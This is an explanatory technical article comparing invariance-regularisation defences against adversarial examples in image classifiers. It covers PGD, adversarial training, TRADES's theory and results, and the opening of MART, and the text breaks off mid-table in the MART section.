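# Invariance regularisation against adversarial examples: TRADES, MART, LBGAT and ARREST compared

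## Adversarial training and the penalty on disagreement

Invariance regularisation is a technique for making image classifiers harder to fool. It trains a neural network on pairs of images, each made up of an ordinary picture and a copy that an attack has altered by an amount people barely notice. A penalty raises the training loss whenever the network responds differently to the two. The technique is a variant of adversarial training, the standard defence against such attacks. The main drawback of adversarial training is that the network makes more mistakes on ordinary images, and researchers use invariance regularisation to reduce this effect.

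In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) class four earlier methods as invariance regularisation: TRADES, MART, LBGAT and ARREST. The four use the same basic attack and many of the same test images, but differ in what the network should match to what.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

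A clean example x is an unmodified image from a dataset, and y is its correct label. An adversarial example x' is a copy of x with small changes that make the classifier mislabel it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They require x' to be "imperceptibly similar" to x, but admit that this phrase is hard to turn into a working definition.

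The usual substitute for a measure of visual similarity is a limit on how much each pixel value may change. An attacker may change every value at once, but each by at most ε, the perturbation budget. This means x' = x + δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the L-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest single change. The common budget is 8/255, which some papers round to 0.031. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each one may move up or down by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 such values, so an attacker can alter the image in many ways even though no single change is large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted the limit as a rough approximation and left better measures to later work.

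Finding a harmful δ takes access to the network's weights and a loss L that grows as the prediction gets worse. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then goes as follows:

1. Start at x plus random noise that stays within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, its sign tells whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
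4. Project back into the budget: where the total change exceeds ε, trim it to ε.
5. Return to step 2 and repeat a set number of times.

One round of this, for a network f, is

x'(t+1) = Π [ x'(t) + α · sign(∇L(f(x'(t)), y)) ]

where Π stands for the projection. The name is a little confusing, since the attack climbs the loss; the "descent" is on its negative. For a concrete case, take a pixel value of 100 and a budget of 8, so that the value must stay between 92 and 108. From a random start at 105, two upward steps of size 2 lead to 107 and then 109, and the projection trims 109 to 108.

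Mądry and colleagues trained their network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using an attack with 7 steps of size 2. The network classified 50.0% of the test images correctly under a 7-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, their hardest test.

To support their case for PGD, Mądry and colleagues launched the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would find points with much higher loss. A one-step attack is a poor substitute, at least at the larger budgets, because networks that they trained against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, showed no resistance to PGD. The restart experiment is good evidence that PGD gets close to the best a gradient attack can do on that loss and those networks. It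 is weaker evidence about attacks that use another loss or no gradients, which is why researchers now also report results under AutoAttack (AA), a stricter set of four attacks.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training (AT) puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images it produces. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, computes the loss on the resulting x', and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. It then discards x' and computes new attacks for the next batch, because the weights have changed. By convention, x' refers to PGD's output even when the classifier still classifies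 it correctly.

The weight update treats x' as fixed although x' depends on the weights, so it is not obvious that this procedure solves the min-max problem. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that stepping against the gradient at the worst-case input lowers the maximum. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates the worst case, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss still fell steadily. If the inner maximum were small for every possible image, no attack within the budget could succeed. PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum, so a network's resistance to PGD is evidence of robustness but does not prove it.

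AT is slow, typically more than ten times slower than standard training according to Zhang and colleagues, because every attack step needs its own pass through the network and back. The more serious cost is in clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. In conference slides, Waseda and colleagues compare the two ways of training ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10:

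| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.17% | 0.00% |
| AT | 82.45% | 50.04% |

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, AT triples the number of mistakes on clean images, from 583 to 1,755, but the network classifies 50.04% of the attacked images correctly, while the standard network gets none right. The slides do not specify the attack used, which affects robust accuracy. In the paper, Waseda and colleagues report 83.77% clean accuracy and only 42.42% under AutoAttack for the same kind of network after AT.

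A bigger network narrows the gap in clean accuracy but doesn't close it. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ARREST, reports that WideResNet-34-10, a 34-layer network with layers ten times the usual width, reached 95.37% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training and 87.14% with AT. The loss is larger on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced LBGAT, reports 78.76% for the same architecture after standard training and 60.90% after AT.

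Mądry and colleagues offer a geometric reason for part of this. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes of side 2ε around the data points, not just the points themselves, which takes a more complicated boundary and so a larger network. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up assigning every image to one class. A simpler reason is that AT computes its loss only on x', not on the network's response to x, so clean accuracy comes as a by-product.

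Researchers compare the four methods mostly on these two networks and four datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, with 200 classes and 500 training images per class. Cui and colleagues shrank its images to 32 by 32 pixels too. Imagenette has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes and only 9,469 training images. Waseda and colleagues used it at 160 by 160 pixels, so it is the only one of the four datasets with reasonably detailed images in these experiments.

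### Measuring disagreement between two responses

A penalty on disagreement can compare any of several responses from a network. Each layer turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones, called activations. The activations of an inner layer are a latent representation of the image, also called its internal features. Suzuki and colleagues write the network as f = g ∘ h, where h maps the image to its latent representation and g is the classifier on top. They take the representation from the penultimate layer, as is usual.

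From the latent representation, the last layer computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a network has three classes and the first is correct. For the clean image, its logits are (1.95, 0.69, 0), which softmax turns into the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so the network classifies the image correctly. After an attack, the probabilities are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and the network picks the second class. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so a penalty on logits is stricter than one on probabilities.

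Cross-entropy (CE), the usual classification loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is −ln 0.7 = 0.357 for the clean image and −ln 0.4 = 0.916 for the adversarial one. Computing it requires the label, and its value does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole probability distributions and needs no label:

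KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k · ln(p_k / q_k)

The KL divergence between p and q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. If p is the clean probabilities and q the adversarial ones, it is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.208. Swapping the two gives 0.234, because the first distribution supplies the weights in the sum. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) put the clean probabilities first in MART, which they presented in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*.

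For latent representations, which are long lists of numbers with no reason to add up to 1, cosine distance is a common choice. For two vectors u and v it is

1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

that is, one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It depends on direction only. If an attack doubled every activation, the cosine distance would stay at zero, while a squared difference would register a large change.

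### The general loss and its open choices

A loss with a penalty on disagreement has two parts:

loss = classification loss + w · D(response to x, response to x')

D is a distance measure, and the weight w sets how much agreement counts. Waseda and colleagues start from a version whose classification loss is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy on x' and the cross-entropy on x. Keeping only the term on x gives standard training, and keeping only the term on x' gives AT.

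The penalty can only help alongside a classification loss, which rewards correct answers. A network that output (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for every image would incur no penalty but would be useless. Reducing the penalty can also increase the classification loss, and vice versa.

The formula doesn't specify which image the classification loss is computed on or what D compares. If the loss is computed on the clean image, it trains the network to be accurate on x, and only the penalty extends that accuracy to x'. If it is computed on the adversarial image, the method is AT with an extra term. D can compare probabilities, logits or latent representations.

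The simplest way to obtain the target is from the network in training, which then processes both x and x'. Batch normalisation (BN) layers rescale activations by the mean and variance of the current batch, so if clean and adversarial images pass through the same BN layers, one set of statistics has to serve both. Alternatively, a second network can process the clean image and supply the target. The penalty then becomes a form of knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to match the outputs or features of a teacher. Engineers mostly use distillation to compress a large network into a small one. Here the teacher is used for its accuracy on clean images, and Cui and colleagues note that the teacher need not be large.

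Whichever network supplies the target, training can reduce D by changing either the clean or the adversarial response. In the three-class example, the penalty shrinks if the adversarial probabilities move towards (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), as intended. It also shrinks if the clean probabilities move towards (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), but then the network misclassifies the clean image too. A stop-gradient prevents this by treating the clean response as fixed, so the loss cannot change the network through it. Freezing a teacher's weights has the same effect.

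The last choice is whether PGD maximises the cross-entropy, to find an x' that the network gets wrong, or D, to find an x' on which the two responses differ most. These searches are quite different for an image that the network already misclassifies, because maximising D may well push the answer towards the correct class.

The four methods settle these choices as follows:

| Choice | TRADES | MART | LBGAT | ARREST |
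|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image that bears the classification loss | Clean | Adversarial | Clean, in the second network only | Adversarial |
| What D compares | Probabilities, by KL divergence | Probabilities, by KL divergence, with more weight where the network gives the correct class a low probability | Logits, by squared difference | Latent representations, by cosine distance |
| Source of the target | The same network | The same network | A second network that trains alongside | A frozen network with standard training |
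| Side that receives gradients | Both | Both | Both networks | Only the network in training |
| What the attack maximises | KL divergence | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy |

Any two columns differ in more than one row. Although TRADES and MART look similar, a gap between their scores could come from the image on which the classification loss is computed, from MART's uneven weighting or from the attack. Separating these causes requires ablations, experiments that change one component of a method and keep the rest fixed.

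## TRADES: matching a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images

A classifier under attack may misclassify the clean image, or it may classify the clean image correctly but change its prediction after a small perturbation. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES to give each kind of failure its own term in the training loss, with an adjustable weight between them. The name is a loose acronym for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization".

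### Natural error and boundary error

The theory behind TRADES covers two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The network gives each input a single score f(x), and the sign of the score is the prediction. The product f(x)·y is therefore positive when the prediction is correct. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero. Zhang and colleagues define three error rates:

- The natural error, R_nat, is the share of clean examples that the classifier gets wrong.
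- The boundary error, R_bdy, is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so that an attack can push them across.
- The robust error, R_rob, is the share for which at least one input within the budget, the clean example included, leads to a wrong answer.

Every robust error is either a natural error or a boundary error, and none is both, so

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

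Robust error is exactly the sum of natural error (100% minus clean accuracy) and boundary error (clean accuracy minus robust accuracy). The ResNet-18 that Waseda and colleagues trained with AT and tested under AutoAttack had a natural error of 16.23% and a boundary error of at least 41.35%. The second figure is a lower bound because a stronger attack might find more failures. Most of the network's failures under attack were on images that it classified correctly when they were unperturbed.

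AT combines these failures in a single loss on x'. Zhang and colleagues object that this loss may estimate the robust error poorly on complicated problems, and that it provides no way to trade one kind of error against the other.

### A distribution on which accuracy and robustness conflict

Zhang and colleagues constructed a toy problem to show that such a trade can be unavoidable. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the correct label alternates between stretches of width ε. With ε = 0.1, numbers from 0 to 0.1 are labelled negative, numbers from 0.1 to 0.2 are labelled positive, and so on up to 1.

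The Bayes-optimal classifier, meaning the rule with the lowest possible natural error, follows the stretches exactly and never errs on clean inputs. But no point is more than 0.1 from a neighbouring stretch, so an attacker can flip the prediction on any input, for instance by moving 0.13 to 0.09. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but it has no decision boundary, so attacks can't change its predictions.

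| Error | Bayes-optimal classifier | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0% | 50% |
| Boundary | 100% | 0% |
| Robust | 100% | 50% |

Here 50% is the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach. Whoever wants it has to accept a natural error of 50% too.

### The upper bound

Training cannot minimise these error rates directly. A tiny change to the weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore usually minimises a surrogate loss φ, which changes gradually. One example is the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). Applied to f(x)·y, it is at least 1 for every wrong answer and zero once the answer is right by a margin of at least 1.

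Write R_φ(f) for the average surrogate loss of f, and mark the lowest achievable values with a star. Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues is then

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + E [ max over x' of φ( f(x')·f(x) / λ ) ]

The left side is the robust error minus the best possible natural error. The first term on the right concerns accuracy on clean inputs, and the second concerns robustness.

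The function ψ⁻¹ takes the amount by which the average surrogate loss exceeds its minimum and gives the largest amount by which the natural error can exceed its own minimum. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so the bound on excess error equals the excess loss. The exponential loss φ(a) = exp(−a) has ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), so an excess loss of only 0.02 allows almost 20 percentage points of excess error. Zhang and colleagues took this part of the bound from earlier work by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe. It holds for "classification-calibrated" losses, those for which minimising the loss also leads to the Bayes-optimal decision.

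The robustness term takes three steps:

1. Drop the condition that the classifier gets x right, and count every x within ε of the decision boundary. This can only raise the total.
2. An input lies that close to the boundary when some x' within the budget has a score of the opposite sign, which makes the product f(x')·f(x) negative.
3. Since φ is at least 1 for negative products, the maximum of φ over x' is at least as large as the count. Dividing by λ does not affect the sign of the product, so any positive λ will do.

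Suppose we use the hinge loss with λ = 1 and the clean score is 2. If the worst attack lowers the score to 1, the product of the two scores is 2 and the penalty is zero. If it lowers the score to −0.5, the product is −1 and the penalty is 2.

The robustness term does not include the label y, so it penalises disagreement between the network's responses to x and x', whatever the right answer is. As a side effect of the first step, the penalty also counts misclassified images near the boundary, even though a change of answer would be a correction for those images.

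Zhang and colleagues call the bound the tightest possible "uniform over all probability distributions and measurable predictors". Their second theorem shows that, for any size of excess error, there exist a distribution, a classifier and a value of λ for which the two sides of the bound are almost equal, so no tighter bound can hold in all cases. The bound may still be loose for a neural network on CIFAR-10. The proof also uses a rather special case, with two input points and a classifier that labels both negative when positive is the better label for both. That classifier has no decision boundary, and its robustness penalty is close to zero. All of its excess error is natural error, so the example is little evidence of how well the penalty tracks vulnerability to attack.

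They also measured the gap between the two sides of the bound on real data, using a small network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 3s under a perturbation budget of 0.1. The gap was 0.006 to 0.007, which they describe as very small. But the network's robust accuracy was about 99.4%, so the left side was also about 0.006, and the bound was roughly twice the error it bounds. That is respectable for a bound of this kind, though the task was very easy.

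### From the bound to the training loss

For two classes, Zhang and colleagues propose to minimise

E [ φ( f(x)·y ) + max over x' of φ( f(x)·f(x') / λ ) ]

This is the right side of the bound without ψ⁻¹. The paper leaves the function out "for simplicity of implementation" and relies on λ to make up for it approximately. As the exponential example shows, ψ⁻¹ can magnify a small excess loss many times over, by a factor that varies during training, and a fixed weight cannot reproduce this. Without ψ⁻¹, the training objective is no longer an upper bound on the robust error, except for the hinge and similar losses.

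Extending the method to ten or a hundred classes departs further from the theorem, and Zhang and colleagues present the extension as a heuristic. Cross-entropy replaces φ in both terms, and a comparison of two whole probability distributions replaces the product of two scores. The constant λ moves from inside the loss to outside it, where it becomes an ordinary weight, 1/λ, which most later papers call β.

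In the original formula, the penalty is the cross-entropy between the network's two outputs, and Zhang and colleagues remark that their order may be exchanged. Later papers, including Cui and colleagues and Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe it as a KL divergence. With p for the clean probabilities and q for the adversarial ones, the usual form of the loss is

loss = CE(p, y) + β · KL(p‖q)

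The earlier three-class example has a clean cross-entropy of 0.357 and a KL divergence of 0.2085. With β = 6, the loss is 0.357 + 6 × 0.2085, or about 1.61, and more than three quarters of it comes from the penalty. With β = 1, the loss is about 0.57. Cui and colleagues put the adversarial probabilities first in the KL term, which would give a loss of 1.76 for β = 6.

Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ by the entropy of p, a measure of how undecided the clean prediction is. The attack cannot change p, so it finds the same x' with either, but the difference matters for the weight update. Suppose a two-class network gives the probabilities (0.51, 0.49) for a clean image and (0.49, 0.51) after an attack. The attack has flipped the answer, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008 because the two distributions are nearly the same. The cross-entropy between them is 0.69. In Theorem 3.1, every flipped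 answer has a loss of at least 1, which makes the right side an upper bound. The KL penalty has no such minimum, so it has to work together with the classification loss, which pushes clean predictions towards high confidence so that a flip requires a large change in the probabilities.

So the theorem motivates TRADES but does not guarantee anything about the networks it produces. Evidence for the method in its usual form has to come from experiments.

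### The training procedure

For each batch of images, TRADES does the following:

1. Compute the clean probabilities p for each image x.
2. Set x' to x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level.
3. Take ten PGD steps of size 0.007 within the budget of 0.031, each in the direction that increases the KL divergence between p and the probabilities for x'.
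4. Compute the loss, CE(p, y) + β · KL(p‖q), where q is the network's output for the final x'.
5. Adjust the weights to lower this loss, with gradients through both p and q.

Step 2 adds noise because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when x' = x, so its gradient is also zero and an attack starting there would never move. The tiny starting noise does not restrict how far the attack can go, since five steps of 0.007 are enough to cross the whole budget.

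Adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, also penalised the difference between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, but it compared logits and used the ordinary cross-entropy attack.

Step 5 has no stop-gradient on p, so the penalty can work against the classification loss. Some later methods are attempts to remove this conflict.

The penalty needs an attack to produce the perturbed image. Zhang and colleagues trained the same WideResNet-34-10 with an older penalty, which compares the responses to x and to a copy with random noise. The network reached 94.64% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0.15% under 20-step PGD. With β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under the same attack, and extending the attack to 1,000 steps lowered its robust accuracy only to 56.43%. An AT network scored 47.04% in the 20-step test. TRADES's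 lead over AT is probably partly due to a weak baseline, since Cui and colleagues trained the same architecture with AT and obtained 52.87%.

TRADES also did well against attacks that its inventors had not chosen. They entered it in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a contest on Tiny ImageNet in which attackers could see only the label a model returned. The organisers scored each model by the average size of the smallest change to an image that made the model fail. TRADES came first among about 2,000 submissions, with a score 11.41% higher than the runner-up's.

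### What the weight β does

In the toy problem, the minimiser tends to the Bayes-optimal classifier as β approaches zero and to the constant classifier as β grows without limit. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, though less extreme. They trained ResNet-18 at ten values of β and attacked it with 20-step PGD. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.53% to 44.68% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01%. Raising it to 5 increased robust accuracy to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy to 81.72%. For each point of robust accuracy gained, clean accuracy fell by about a quarter of a point in the lower range and nine tenths of a point in the upper one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range of β.

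Cui and colleagues tested the two usual settings, β = 1 and β = 6, with WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack. The last two columns of the table follow from decomposing the robust error.

| Dataset | β | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 88.64% | 48.11% | 11.36% | 40.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 84.92% | 52.64% | 15.08% | 32.28% |
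| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 62.37% | 22.24% | 37.63% | 40.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 56.50% | 26.87% | 43.50% | 29.63% |

The larger weight reduces the boundary error by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 10 on CIFAR-100. The natural error grows at the same time and offsets part of this reduction, so robust accuracy rises by only about 4.5 points on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls by 3.7 points, which makes the exchange slightly favourable. On CIFAR-100 it falls by 5.9 points, more than robust accuracy gains.

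The measured benefit of a large β depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the network with β = 6 scores 7.5 points higher than the one with β = 1 under 20-step PGD, but only 4.5 points higher under AutoAttack. Part of the apparent benefit is thus resistance to PGD in particular, and in some TRADES runs the PGD score is inflated by much more than this.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

The toy problem proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Tsipras and colleagues had already given a similar example. Researchers disagree about whether the conflict is inherent in photographs. If it is, a method like TRADES can only choose a point on a fixed trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy; otherwise, a better method could improve both at once.

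The toy problem's main weakness as a model of images is that the attack changes the correct answer. The number 0.13 belongs to the positive class and 0.09 to the negative class, so a classifier that changes its prediction between them is right both times. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, consider only perturbations that don't change the correct label. They argue that an accurate and robust classifier must exist for such perturbations because people are an example. A person who recognises a dog in a photograph still recognises it after an imperceptible change.

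*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), whose co-authors include TRADES's first author, Hongyang Zhang, made a similar case by measuring distances between images. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, which means that at least one pixel value differs by 54 of the 255 levels. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class is 0.220. An attacker may move each value by only 8 levels, so the attacked versions of two such images can never coincide, whereas the classes in the toy problem touch.

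They then proved that if all images of different classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and withstands every perturbation up to r. This classifier computes the distance from an input to the nearest possible image of each class and chooses the class with the smallest distance. A clean image is at distance zero from its own class. After a change of at most r, it is still within r of its own class and at least r from all others.

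This answers the toy example, but it is weaker evidence about what a network can learn, because the construction needs the distance to every possible image of a class and a training set contains only a few thousand. The measured separation is also less informative than it looks, because two different photographs nearly always differ by more than 16 levels in at least one of 3,072 values, whatever they show. The same separation would therefore probably appear if the CIFAR-10 labels were shuffled at random, and no method could learn to predict shuffled labels for new images.

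Separation is not strictly necessary either. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) allows the two classes to overlap and bounds the distance between the boundary of the best robust classifier and that of the Bayes-optimal one. If the classifier may take any shape, the distance is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε when the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, so the two boundaries nearly coincide for a small budget. This does not contradict the toy problem, where the stretches shrink along with ε, because the paper keeps the distribution fixed. The paper extends the result to finite training sets, but the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10-sized images and a budget of 8/255, that number would have more than 6,900 digits.

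Several papers show that a robust classifier can exist but be hard to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that even in a simple data model, learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the learning algorithm. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a particularly clear example. All inputs but one form a string of binary values, and the label is an arbitrary function of that string. The last input is a very small number whose sign always matches the label. A classifier that reads only the last input is perfectly accurate, but an attacker can set that input to zero. A classifier that computes the arbitrary function is perfectly robust, but learning it requires seeing nearly every string. With 30 binary values there are about a billion strings,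 so 50,000 training examples would cover fewer than one in 20,000, and the learner could only guess the labels of the rest.

Network size can also be an obstacle. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that for some data, high robust accuracy on new examples requires a network whose size is exponential in the number of input dimensions. This holds even when clean classification is easy because a flat boundary separates the classes by a wide margin. These are worst-case constructions, and photographs may well not require such large networks. But they show that the existence of a robust and accurate classifier does not guarantee that training can find it.

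Raghunathan and colleagues attribute AT's lower clean accuracy to limited training data. Their simplest example is a linear model with three weights, whose true values are (1, 0, 1). From one training example, (0, 0, 1), the learner can determine only the third weight. It picks the smallest weights that fit the data, (0, 0, 1), so its first weight is off by 1 and its second is correct. Now add a second example, (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 1. The smallest weights that fit both are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight is now wrong. If the second input's variance is more than three times the first's, predictions on ordinary inputs get worse. The added example had the correct target, and it did harm only because there were too few other examples to correct the second weight. In this account, adversarial examples have the same effect as the added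 example.

The explanation implies that the cost in clean accuracy should shrink as data grows, and on CIFAR-10 Raghunathan and colleagues found that it does. They also tested a remedy, robust self-training. A network with standard training first assigns labels to 500,000 unlabelled images, and a second network then trains robustly on these together with the original 50,000. With WideResNet-28-10 and 20-step PGD, the results were:

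| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Consistency penalty only on unlabelled images | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Additional data improved the clean and robust accuracy of TRADES by 5.7 and 7.7 points, which would be impossible if the network had already been on a fixed trade-off curve between the two. The clean-accuracy gap to standard training with the same images narrowed from 11.2 points to 6.7. Applying only the disagreement penalty, which needs no labels, to the unlabelled images (fourth row) gained hardly any robustness over plain TRADES and lost some clean accuracy. The network also needed targets for the new images.

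Yang and colleagues found further signs that the difficulty of being both accurate and robust lies in generalising to new images. Their TRADES network with β = 6 correctly classified 98.9% of its clean CIFAR-10 training images and about 91% of the attacked ones. On test images, it scored 84.5% on clean images and 48.6% under 10-step PGD. Adding dropout, a standard technique that reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training, raised robust test accuracy to 52.3% and left clean accuracy about the same.

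*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with clean-trained ones. Where figures for the same architecture were available, the robust models were still less accurate on clean images, by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100. An inherent trade-off would produce this gap, but so would training sets that are still too small and training methods that are still imperfect. The experiments with additional data and dropout favour the second explanation, at least for part of the gap. On that view, β sets the compromise between clean and robust accuracy for a given dataset and training method, and changing what the network has to match, or which images are weighted most heavily, could still improve both.

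## MART: a stronger penalty on misclassified examples

MART stands for "Misclassification Aware adveRsarial Training". Like TRADES, it penalises the KL divergence between the network's clean and adversarial predictions, but the penalty is heavier for images that the network gets wrong before any attack. Wang and colleagues arrived at it by noticing that AT and TRADES attack every training image alike, including those the network already misclassifies. By the usual definition, these images have no adversarial examples, because an adversarial example is a changed copy of an image that the network classified correctly before the change.

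### The pilot experiment

To test whether the distinction matters, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with AT and 10-step PGD. The network misclassified 13% of the clean training images, about 6,500. They put these images in one subset and an equal number of correctly classified images in another. They then retrained the network several times, each time changing how they treated only one subset, and measured robust accuracy on test images under 20-step PGD.

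| Change to training | Applied to misclassified images | Applied to correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Robust accuracy drops drastically | Drops slightly |
| Weak one-step attack instead of PGD | Hardly changes | Tends to fall |
| KL penalty added to the cross-entropy | Rises significantly | Rises, but less |

The result in the second row is not very surprising. If the network misclassifies x, even a weak attack produces an x' that it also misclassifies, so a stronger attack adds little.

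Earlier work had found that removing a small part of the training data does not reduce robustness. The first row led Wang and colleagues to think this finding failed for misclassified images, but they had left those images unperturbed rather than removing them. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) did remove the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with the highest error over the course of training. Robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%.

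In their account, hard images contain mainly features that an attacker can override, and a network under AT can fit them only by memorising them. A network trained with the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while one trained without them scored 0%. This suggests a different reading of the first row, in which hard images without perturbation teach the network to rely on fragile features. The evidence for MART is the third row, which doesn't depend on this dispute.

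### From counting errors to a loss

Write h(x) for the class that the network predicts, and 1(·) for an indicator that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a correctly classified image, Wang and colleagues define the risk as 1(h(x') ≠ y), which is 1 when the attack succeeds. For a misclassified image, they add 1(h(x) ≠ h(x')), which is 1 when the two predictions differ. Correctly classified images don't need the extra term, because there h(x) = y and the two indicators are identical. One formula covers both cases:

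risk = average of [ 1(h(x') ≠ y) + 1(h(x) ≠ h(x')) · 1(h(x) ≠ y) ]

With a perfect attack, the first term is 1 for every misclassified image, because the unperturbed image lies within the budget and is already an error. Only the second term can fall until the network learns to classify x correctly. Wang and colleagues argue that minimising the ordinary risk directly may be too hard for such images, so the extra term gives training an easier goal, stability. This goal is a little odd, because it favours giving the original and perturbed images the same wrong label over giving them two different wrong labels. It makes sense only if stability around difficult training images carries over to new images.

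Each indicator needs a smooth surrogate, as did the error rates behind TRADES. Again, p stands for the clean probabilities and q for the adversarial ones.

The error on x' becomes the boosted cross-entropy:

BCE(q, y) = −ln q_y − ln(1 − max over k ≠ y of q_k)

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is a margin term, which grows with the probability of the strongest wrong class. In the three-class example, q is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), so the two parts are 0.916 and 0.693. If q were (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the network would classify the example correctly, and the margin term would fall to 0.357 while the cross-entropy stayed at 0.916. Wang and colleagues justify adding the margin term on the grounds that adversarial examples require a more complicated decision boundary, and they grant that other boosted losses might work too.

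The disagreement between the two predictions becomes KL(p‖q), as in TRADES.

MART replaces the condition that the network misclassifies x with the soft weight 1 − p_y. A misclassified image always has p_y below 0.5, so its weight is above 0.5. But a correctly classified image can also have a weight above 0.5. For example, one with clean probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has a weight of 0.6. MART therefore weights images by how little confidence the network has in the correct class, rather than by whether it misclassifies them.

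The full loss is

loss = BCE(q, y) + λ · KL(p‖q) · (1 − p_y)

With λ = 5, the three-class example gives 1.609 + 5 × 0.2085 × 0.3, or about 1.92. The penalty contributes only 0.31 of this. For an image whose correct class gets a clean probability of 0.2, the same divergence costs more than twice as much:

| Clean probability of the correct class | Weight | MART penalty | Penalty without the weight |
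|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.04 |
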